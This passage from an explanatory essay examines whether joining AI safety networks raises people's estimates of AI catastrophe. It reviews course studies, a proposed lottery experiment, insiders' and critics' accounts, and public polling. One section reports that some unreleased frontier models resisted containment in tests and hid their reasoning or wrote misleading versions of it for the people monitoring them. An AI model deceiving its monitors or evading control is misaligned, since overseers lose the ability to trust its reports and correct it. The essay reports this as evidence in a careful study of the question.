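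Later courses kept better records, but not of participants' risk estimates. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* uses measures such as attendance, ratings of the reading material and how well participants feel they understand it. These measures don't show whether the course changed anyone's estimate of the risk.

One organisation that did follow its rejected applicants is Leaf, which runs courses for teenagers on how to do the most good. Its 2023 residential programme had 755 applicants. Three months after the programme, Leaf compared the participants with applicants it had narrowly rejected, adjusting for differences between them. *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* calls the results disappointing. Leaf found some evidence of positive changes, but too little to justify the cost, so it stopped prioritising residential programmes.

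Leaf's participants usually report much larger changes when it asks them directly. Most participants in its early 2024 online courses said their views about the world's most important problems had changed. In the winter 2026 courses, which 3,901 people applied for and 320 completed, 82.5% said so. These were different programmes, and views could have changed in any direction, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with people's own accounts of how much a course changed them.

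James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh surveyed attendees of a 2023 effective altruism conference in Australia before the event and six months later, and compared them with people who did not go. The results were similarly modest, with no clear lasting change in attitudes or behaviour. The groups had only about 40 people each and differed from the start. The study would have needed about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. Many attendees were already so involved that a conference could hardly have made them more so.

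### What a randomised study of membership would need

Existing studies have randomised only trivial exposures, such as five headlines, while studies of more substantial ones follow people who chose them. A fellowship with more good applicants than places could randomise admission by holding a lottery among those near the cut-off. This might lower the quality of its intake only slightly. Yale's effective altruism group found no relation between the scores it had given applicants and how involved they later became, though a group at the London School of Economics found that its scores predicted performance to some extent.

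Applicants would have to give a risk estimate before the lottery and say how much they had already read. Someone with no connection to the fellowship should collect the estimates then and again over several years, so that nobody feels obliged to please their hosts. The later surveys must include people who drop out and people who lost the lottery. Reaching those who lost takes effort and probably money. When a training programme called Future Academy tried to survey its 30 best rejected applicants, only 14 answered.

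To separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of colleagues, the study would need a third group that is paid to read the same material alone. If this group becomes as worried as the fellows, the arguments are probably enough to explain the change. If the fellows become more worried than this group, their colleagues made a difference, though perhaps by answering objections that someone reading alone could not resolve.

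Such a study would have to be large. Individual estimates vary widely, so a standard deviation of 25 percentage points is plausible. Detecting a difference of 6 points, about the size of the rise at Harvard, would then take roughly 280 people in each group. If a third of the lottery's losers found another way into the network, the measured difference would shrink to about 4 points, and each group would need about 625 people. Asking everyone for an estimate beforehand could reduce these numbers considerably. Even so, several fellowships would have to cooperate, because a large one takes just over 100 people at a time and many take fewer than 30.

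Programs may not want to choose participants by lot. MATS, a large research fellowship, relies on volunteer mentors who choose their own fellows and would object to a lottery. Its staff also think powerful AI may be only a few years away, so they are reluctant to risk a weaker intake for a result that would take 6 to 18 months to arrive.

An easier experiment would turn nobody away. Large introductory courses already divide students into small discussion groups, each with a leader. An organiser could record each leader's risk estimate, then randomly assign students to groups that fit their timetables. Everyone would read the same arguments, but some would discuss them with a leader who puts the risk at 50% and others with one who puts it at 2%. If students' estimates moved towards their leader's, that would be direct evidence of personal influence.

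An accident can also determine who attends an event, as a lottery would. In 2012, Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, de Leon and McQuillin (2018) used the cancellation to estimate that presenting an article at the conference raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. If an AI safety conference were cancelled at short notice, researchers could compare the people who had registered with attendees from other years. This would show how one conference affects people's risk estimates, provided the organisers had asked for those estimates at registration.

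## Accounts by members, critics and outside observers

Nobody has randomly assigned people to join an AI safety network, but members, former members and visitors have described what joining is like. Their accounts can show how selection and influence work in individual cases. They are poor evidence of how often either happens, because journalists pick people with good stories, and former members who write about a community tend to have strong feelings about it.

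### Careers, forums and prizes

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study of AI safety culture in the journal *First Monday*. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. According to a summary by Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, they examined four activities: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research on AI safety, and prize competitions.

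The study begins with an imaginary computer science student, whose path the team considers similar to that of many real students. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and forum debates about AI, and chooses a career reducing the risk from AI. The student then builds language models at a tech company and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums, so one community has supplied the reading, the career plan and the research.

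A newcomer in this position could easily count one opinion several times. The same risk estimate may appear in a forum post, a forecast and a research paper, and seem like three independent findings even though the three writers had all read each other's work. But the student was already interested in AI ethics and looking for like-minded people before joining anything, so the example involves selection as well as influence.

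Ahmed's team describes the channels through which beliefs could spread, but did not measure whether those channels changed anyone's estimate. Many established fields also have career advisers, journals and prizes. A trainee cardiologist learns from cardiologists, reads what they recommend and adopts most of their opinions, usually for good reason. AI safety is more distinctive in how deliberately it has recruited. Members themselves call this "field-building", according to UC Santa Cruz's introduction to a talk by Ahmed (2025).

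Much of that building took place outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's baggage this way, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. One such strength is that university researchers often have to convince colleagues who don't care whether the conclusion is true.

### Recruiting people who already agree

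An organiser who wants the field to grow has a reason to look for people who share the concern. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game* describes how a new organiser might decide that bringing in "two other people like me" would do more good than working alone. The post jokingly calls this a pyramid scheme, since nobody would do any research if everyone only recruited. A recruiter who looks for people "like me" will also tend to reproduce the views the field already has.

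Some early hiring happened among friends. *Among the AI Doomsayers*, a *New Yorker* article (Marantz, 2024), reports that Katja Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014 with Paul Christiano, then her boyfriend, and that the first employees included two of their six roommates. Many small organisations start this way, but when employers hire from their own household, most of the selection happens before anyone reads an application.

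Larger organisations can select just as strongly without meaning to exclude anyone. A charity that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe will reasonably prefer applicants who think one could happen, and most people who think the idea is silly won't apply. The same happens with grants and, as the organisers of the 2026 summit acknowledged, with invitations. None of these sources reports how many sceptics were turned down for jobs or grants, so the size of the effect is unknown.

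The field lets in people who disagree with its standard views. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more opposition to those views than expected, including to the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. The field seemed more divided than an outsider might think. This suggests that pressure to conform is not strong, although people can disagree about how a catastrophe would happen and still all think one is likely.

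### Sharing a home and a social life

Marantz reports that members of these networks often meet online and end up sharing houses in the Bay Area, and that some raise and homeschool their children together. Some have given away their savings because they expected that within a few years money would be useless or everyone would be dead. They are presumably sincere, but giving away their savings has also made it painful to conclude that they were wrong. Someone whose home, job and friends all come from one network also has a lot to lose by falling out with it.

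Grace's own history is a fairly clear case of influence. On her first visit to San Francisco in 2008, a friend of a friend met her at the airport and tried to convince her that AI was the gravest threat to humanity. She wasn't sure, but thought the idea deserved a few weeks' attention. She later moved into a house in Santa Clara with about 14 other people, part of the inner circle of what became MIRI. By 2014 everyone she knew seemed quite worried, and she started AI Impacts partly to find out whether they should be.

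However, Grace did not simply adopt her friends' opinion. She told Marantz that she could only narrow her risk estimate to between 10% and 90%. At a dinner in her Berkeley apartment, her friend Paul Crowley put his estimate at "well above eighty per cent", while the other guests were reluctant to give a number and deferred to Grace. One of them was Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute. He asked whether intelligence is dangerous in itself, and Grace pointed out that mice do fine even though elephants exist.

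Marantz found the guests surprisingly patient about reconsidering basic assumptions, though they may have been more patient because a reporter was in the room. Rosenberg's presence shows how hard it is to find a complete outsider in this field, since his institute ran the debates between sceptics and concerned people.

The networks can influence people long before they move to Berkeley. *The Real Life Consequences of Silicon Valley’s AI Obsession* (Huet, 2023), a Bloomberg article, describes Sonia Joseph, who first read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 14. Few 14-year-olds have a settled view of AI, and a survey of new fellows would miss any influence that began so early.

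### Pressure, or help in taking an odd idea seriously

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives an insider's criticism in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). He observes that people who move to the Bay Area often raise their risk estimates. He suspects that leaders there treat high estimates as the rational ones, which rewards people for being persuaded and for finding more arguments for high risk.

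Sempere's example from his own circle concerns a method used by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who divides the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities. This tends to give lower estimates. (Six steps that are each 80% likely have only about a 26% chance of all happening.) Nate Soares of MIRI argued that the method is biased. Sempere thought it was sensible to give some weight to both Soares's argument and the method, but he felt pressure to drop the method altogether.

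An employee in research communications at MIRI replied in the comments that Soares's arguments were good but had not "debunked" the opposing view, and that Sempere was right to resist anyone who said they had. The commenter also thought that social pressure outside these communities against worrying about AI was stronger than any pressure inside them. The idea of AI killing everyone had always sounded weird and too much like science fiction, the commenter wrote, and having friends to discuss it with made it possible to weigh the arguments properly.

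Sempere and the MIRI employee both think that being around worried people can influence how someone sees the risk. They disagree about whether this influence adds a bias or removes one, and comparing people's risk estimates before and after they move to Berkeley would not settle that.

Sempere's harshest evidence comes from a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking. The co-founder wrote after leaving that the workshops had a usually hidden aim of "luring people into being scared about AI risk" and perhaps recruiting them for projects like MIRI's. Sempere had helped with a summer camp for teenagers that CFAR organised until 2019, and thought that isolating people from their normal lives made them more receptive to strange ideas, whether true or false. An instructor told him that the camp has since separated from CFAR and tried to fix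 these problems.

The MIRI employee had attended two CFAR workshops, in 2013 and 2018, and found neither dishonest. But the employee had heard conflicting stories, did not trust every former staff member to report accurately, and thought the co-founder's account described a realistic way for such an organisation to go wrong. Even if the co-founder's account is accurate, it is evidence of what some organisers wanted, not of how many participants became more worried or stayed worried.

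### Deferring at a discount

Someone who works at 80,000 Hours explained in the same comments how they reached an estimate of about 5% for this century. They found the arguments of well-informed, very worried people persuasive, which led them to a middling-high figure. They then lowered it because of concerns like Sempere's about the Bay Area, an approach they called deferring "at a discount".

An estimate made this way still depends on the networks, even though it is far below theirs. If opinion in Berkeley became twice as pessimistic for no good reason, this person's 5% would probably rise too. The commenter noted that discounting could encourage people in the Bay Area to exaggerate in order to bring others closer to the figure they wanted. A second reader did not see that happening, but suspected that people say 5% when they mean that they can't rule something out, since hardly anyone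 says 0.1%.

A career adviser at 80,000 Hours described trying to prevent deference by explaining the reasons for each claim, saying how confident they are, and encouraging people to think for themselves. This may work well, but advisers also suggest what to read, so someone can reach a conclusion on their own from a reading list that another person chose.

### Are the arguments selected too?

Selection can affect arguments as well as people. Sempere points out that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case that AI is dangerous, and that no comparable community has put as much effort into the case against. A reader who compares the two fairly may therefore find the case for danger much stronger, whichever is right.

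A colleague in Samotsvety compared this to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full-time defending Christianity than attacking it, so defenders have an answer ready for every common objection and sincerely feel that they win the debates. In AI, a neuroscientist or engineer who hears the case for catastrophe and thinks it absurd will usually go back to neuroscience or engineering. Their explanation of their doubts might be weak if they had to give it on the spot, but it might not be if they had spent years on it.

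Newcomers also tend to meet the worried side separately from one another. Some enthusiasts say that each newcomer has a different reason for doubt, which they can answer in conversation. Sempere thinks this makes persuasion too easy, because each sceptic has to defend one objection against a community's accumulated replies and nobody weighs all the objections together.

How much this matters depends mainly on how many good objections nobody has found yet, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten good arguments exist on each side, and each argument for danger multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 1.5, while each argument against divides them by 1.5. Someone who starts at 5% and hears all twenty will finish at 5%. But if researchers have found nine of the arguments for danger and only three against, the same person will finish at about 37%, even if nobody lies or reasons badly. If researchers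 have found eight against instead of three, the person will finish at about 7%.

The MIRI employee thought there were few. Many people have looked for reasons not to worry, though often only hard enough to win a casual argument or write an editorial. The commenter also thought effective altruists and rationalists look for flaws in their own arguments more than apologists do. After years of debate, even ten times as much effort on one side should matter little, because the extra effort goes into finding the thousandth argument rather than the tenth. People can also examine the existing arguments themselves.

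The commenter also cited as evidence a list they had published of reasons to worry less. Another reader replied that this was a single post, and that MIRI had written much more about danger. Sempere noted that the commenter worked in communications at MIRI, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to argue the opposite.

The MIRI employee warned Sempere against reasoning that would let him dismiss worried people whatever they said. If they gave mostly arguments for danger, he could say they were filtering the evidence, and if they gave equal numbers on both sides, he could say they couldn't really be that worried. Sempere answered that he was not accusing anyone of hiding anything, since the imbalance could arise from honest people choosing what to work on. He said he would still change his mind in response to experiments, proofs, very compelling arguments or what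 he saw AI do, but would give weaker arguments less weight.

His argument is a good reason to give less weight to the number and polish of the arguments for danger. It doesn't show whether the missing arguments would support or weaken the case for danger, and the same pattern occurs where the better-prepared side is right, as Sempere's colleague found when arguing for evolution against creationists. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate was a small test. No objection the sceptics raised moved most of the concerned group far, but the debate lasted only eight weeks, much less time than a career spent on the question.

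### The charge of ideology

Some critics think the networks' beliefs are an ideology spread by wealthy backers and social ties. The best-known version comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their 2024 paper, they argue that the values behind the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They say AGI developers use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability, and they want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

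Their paper appeared in the same special issue as Ahmed's. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors made the related claim that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science journals can publish.

Parts of this fit the history of the networks. Bostrom and Sandberg were both Extropians before they worked together at Oxford, and one fortune has paid for much of the field. Money can explain why hundreds of people make a living working on their worries about AI, but it explains less well how the worry began. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts. Yudkowsky turned from promoting AI to fearing it before effective altruism existed.

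A stronger reply is that Gebru and Torres set out to explain the ideologies behind the race to build AGI, not why people worry about AI. A note by Globaia makes this point, and adds that not everyone connected with these movements holds all the views they describe. MIRI wants to stop that race. The same ideas lead some people to build AGI and others to campaign for a ban, so they can't by themselves explain why someone puts the risk at 25% instead of 5%.

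Gebru and Torres could answer that both groups share the premise that AGI is coming and will be enormously powerful. But the sceptics in the 2023 debate largely shared that premise too, and their risk estimates were still tiny.

Eugenic origins would not make the beliefs false either. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, but the correlation coefficient is still valid. The critics' account is more useful as a warning about who gets funded and heard than as an explanation of risk estimates.

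### Hinton, Bengio and people who became less worried

The cases of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio suggest that these networks are not the only source of alarm about AI. They and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on the methods behind modern AI. Neither Hinton nor Bengio made his career in effective altruism or the rationalist community. Hinton was in his mid-seventies when he left Google in 2023 and began warning the public.

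Bengio told Marantz that he had known about the theoretical risk for decades but had thought it about as likely as an asteroid hitting the Earth, "a fraction of a fraction of a per cent". After ChatGPT came out and he saw how fast the models were improving, he began to wonder whether the chance might be 10%. Seeing the technology changed his mind much more than decades of knowing the argument had, which fits the shared-circumstances explanation. The argument may still have mattered, since it gave him a reason to see an impressive chatbot as a warning.

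However, LeCun had the same training, shared the same prize and saw the same news, and was not alarmed. Machine learning researchers' median estimate also did not rise in the year ChatGPT appeared. Hinton and Bengio became famous converts partly because they were unusual. Their cases show that an expert can become alarmed without joining these networks, but two cases are little evidence of how a typical 25-year-old in Berkeley came to be worried.

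Some people with close contact became less worried, or never became as worried as their colleagues. Sempere describes his post as largely an argument with his former self, who had absorbed the views common around CFAR, MIRI and LessWrong between 2016 and 2019. He now puts the chance of doom at about 10%, and thinks estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes are probably wrong. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was sceptical during Yudkowsky's early campaign, later worked on AI safety at OpenAI. He told Marantz that Yudkowsky had become fatalistic while many others had grown more hopeful of making AI safe.

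These cases count against the idea that contact with the networks steadily raises everyone's estimates. But Sempere's 10% is still twice the median among AI researchers. He may have kept part of what he learned, as the Bennington graduates kept their politics, or he may always have found the risk more plausible than most people do. Former members who stopped caring about AI would be more informative, but they are the least likely to write about it at length.

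### Staff who see unreleased models

People at AI companies know things that outsiders don't. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November, draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released. In tests, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think these problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

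The best case for shared circumstances as an explanation of concern comes from employees of two rival companies, who are watching different models and reporting similar problems. Many presumably have money at stake in their company's success, so their warnings go against their own interests. The companies do not dismiss the danger. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

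The employees are not independent of the networks, though. Both companies are in San Francisco and have hired AI safety specialists who came through the networks. Mills does not report whether employees with no such ties are equally worried, which would be the most useful comparison. Employees can also think a model is unsafe to release without expecting human extinction, and the article includes no risk estimates. People willing to talk to a reporter about safety are probably more worried than their colleagues.

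This private information can't explain fears that came before it. AI safety specialists were already giving high estimates in 2021, and MIRI had been warning about AI for well over a decade by then. Nobody had a model like these to test at the time. What employees see now may justify those earlier fears and may be making more people worried. Outsiders have also seen some of the evidence, because unreleased models were behind public events such as the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

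### A worried public

Concern about AI is now common among Americans who have probably never heard of LessWrong. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a CBS News poll the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

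Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly selected people, and all found more negative than positive views of AI. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans (56% versus 49%). The ratio of concerned to excited people was already about two to one in 2021, before ChatGPT, and has since passed five to one.

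These answers are not risk estimates, and many people are also thinking of other dangers, such as losing their jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. The public can also be less pessimistic than specialists about specific events, as it was about lesser AI disasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

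Public opinion doesn't simply follow alarming news. The Quinnipiac poll came out after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, yet 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. However, Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had cooled towards AI after two years of improving attitudes.

Widespread concern gives the networks more worried people to recruit. It doesn't explain why their members give such high probabilities, since most worried Americans have not spent years working out a number.

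Public concern also makes the networks' influence harder to measure. Books, interviews and campaigns by people in the networks have reached millions of outsiders and may be part of the reason they are worried. If so, a researcher who subtracts the change in outsiders' concern from the change in members' concern will underestimate the networks' influence, because the networks caused some of the outsiders' change too.
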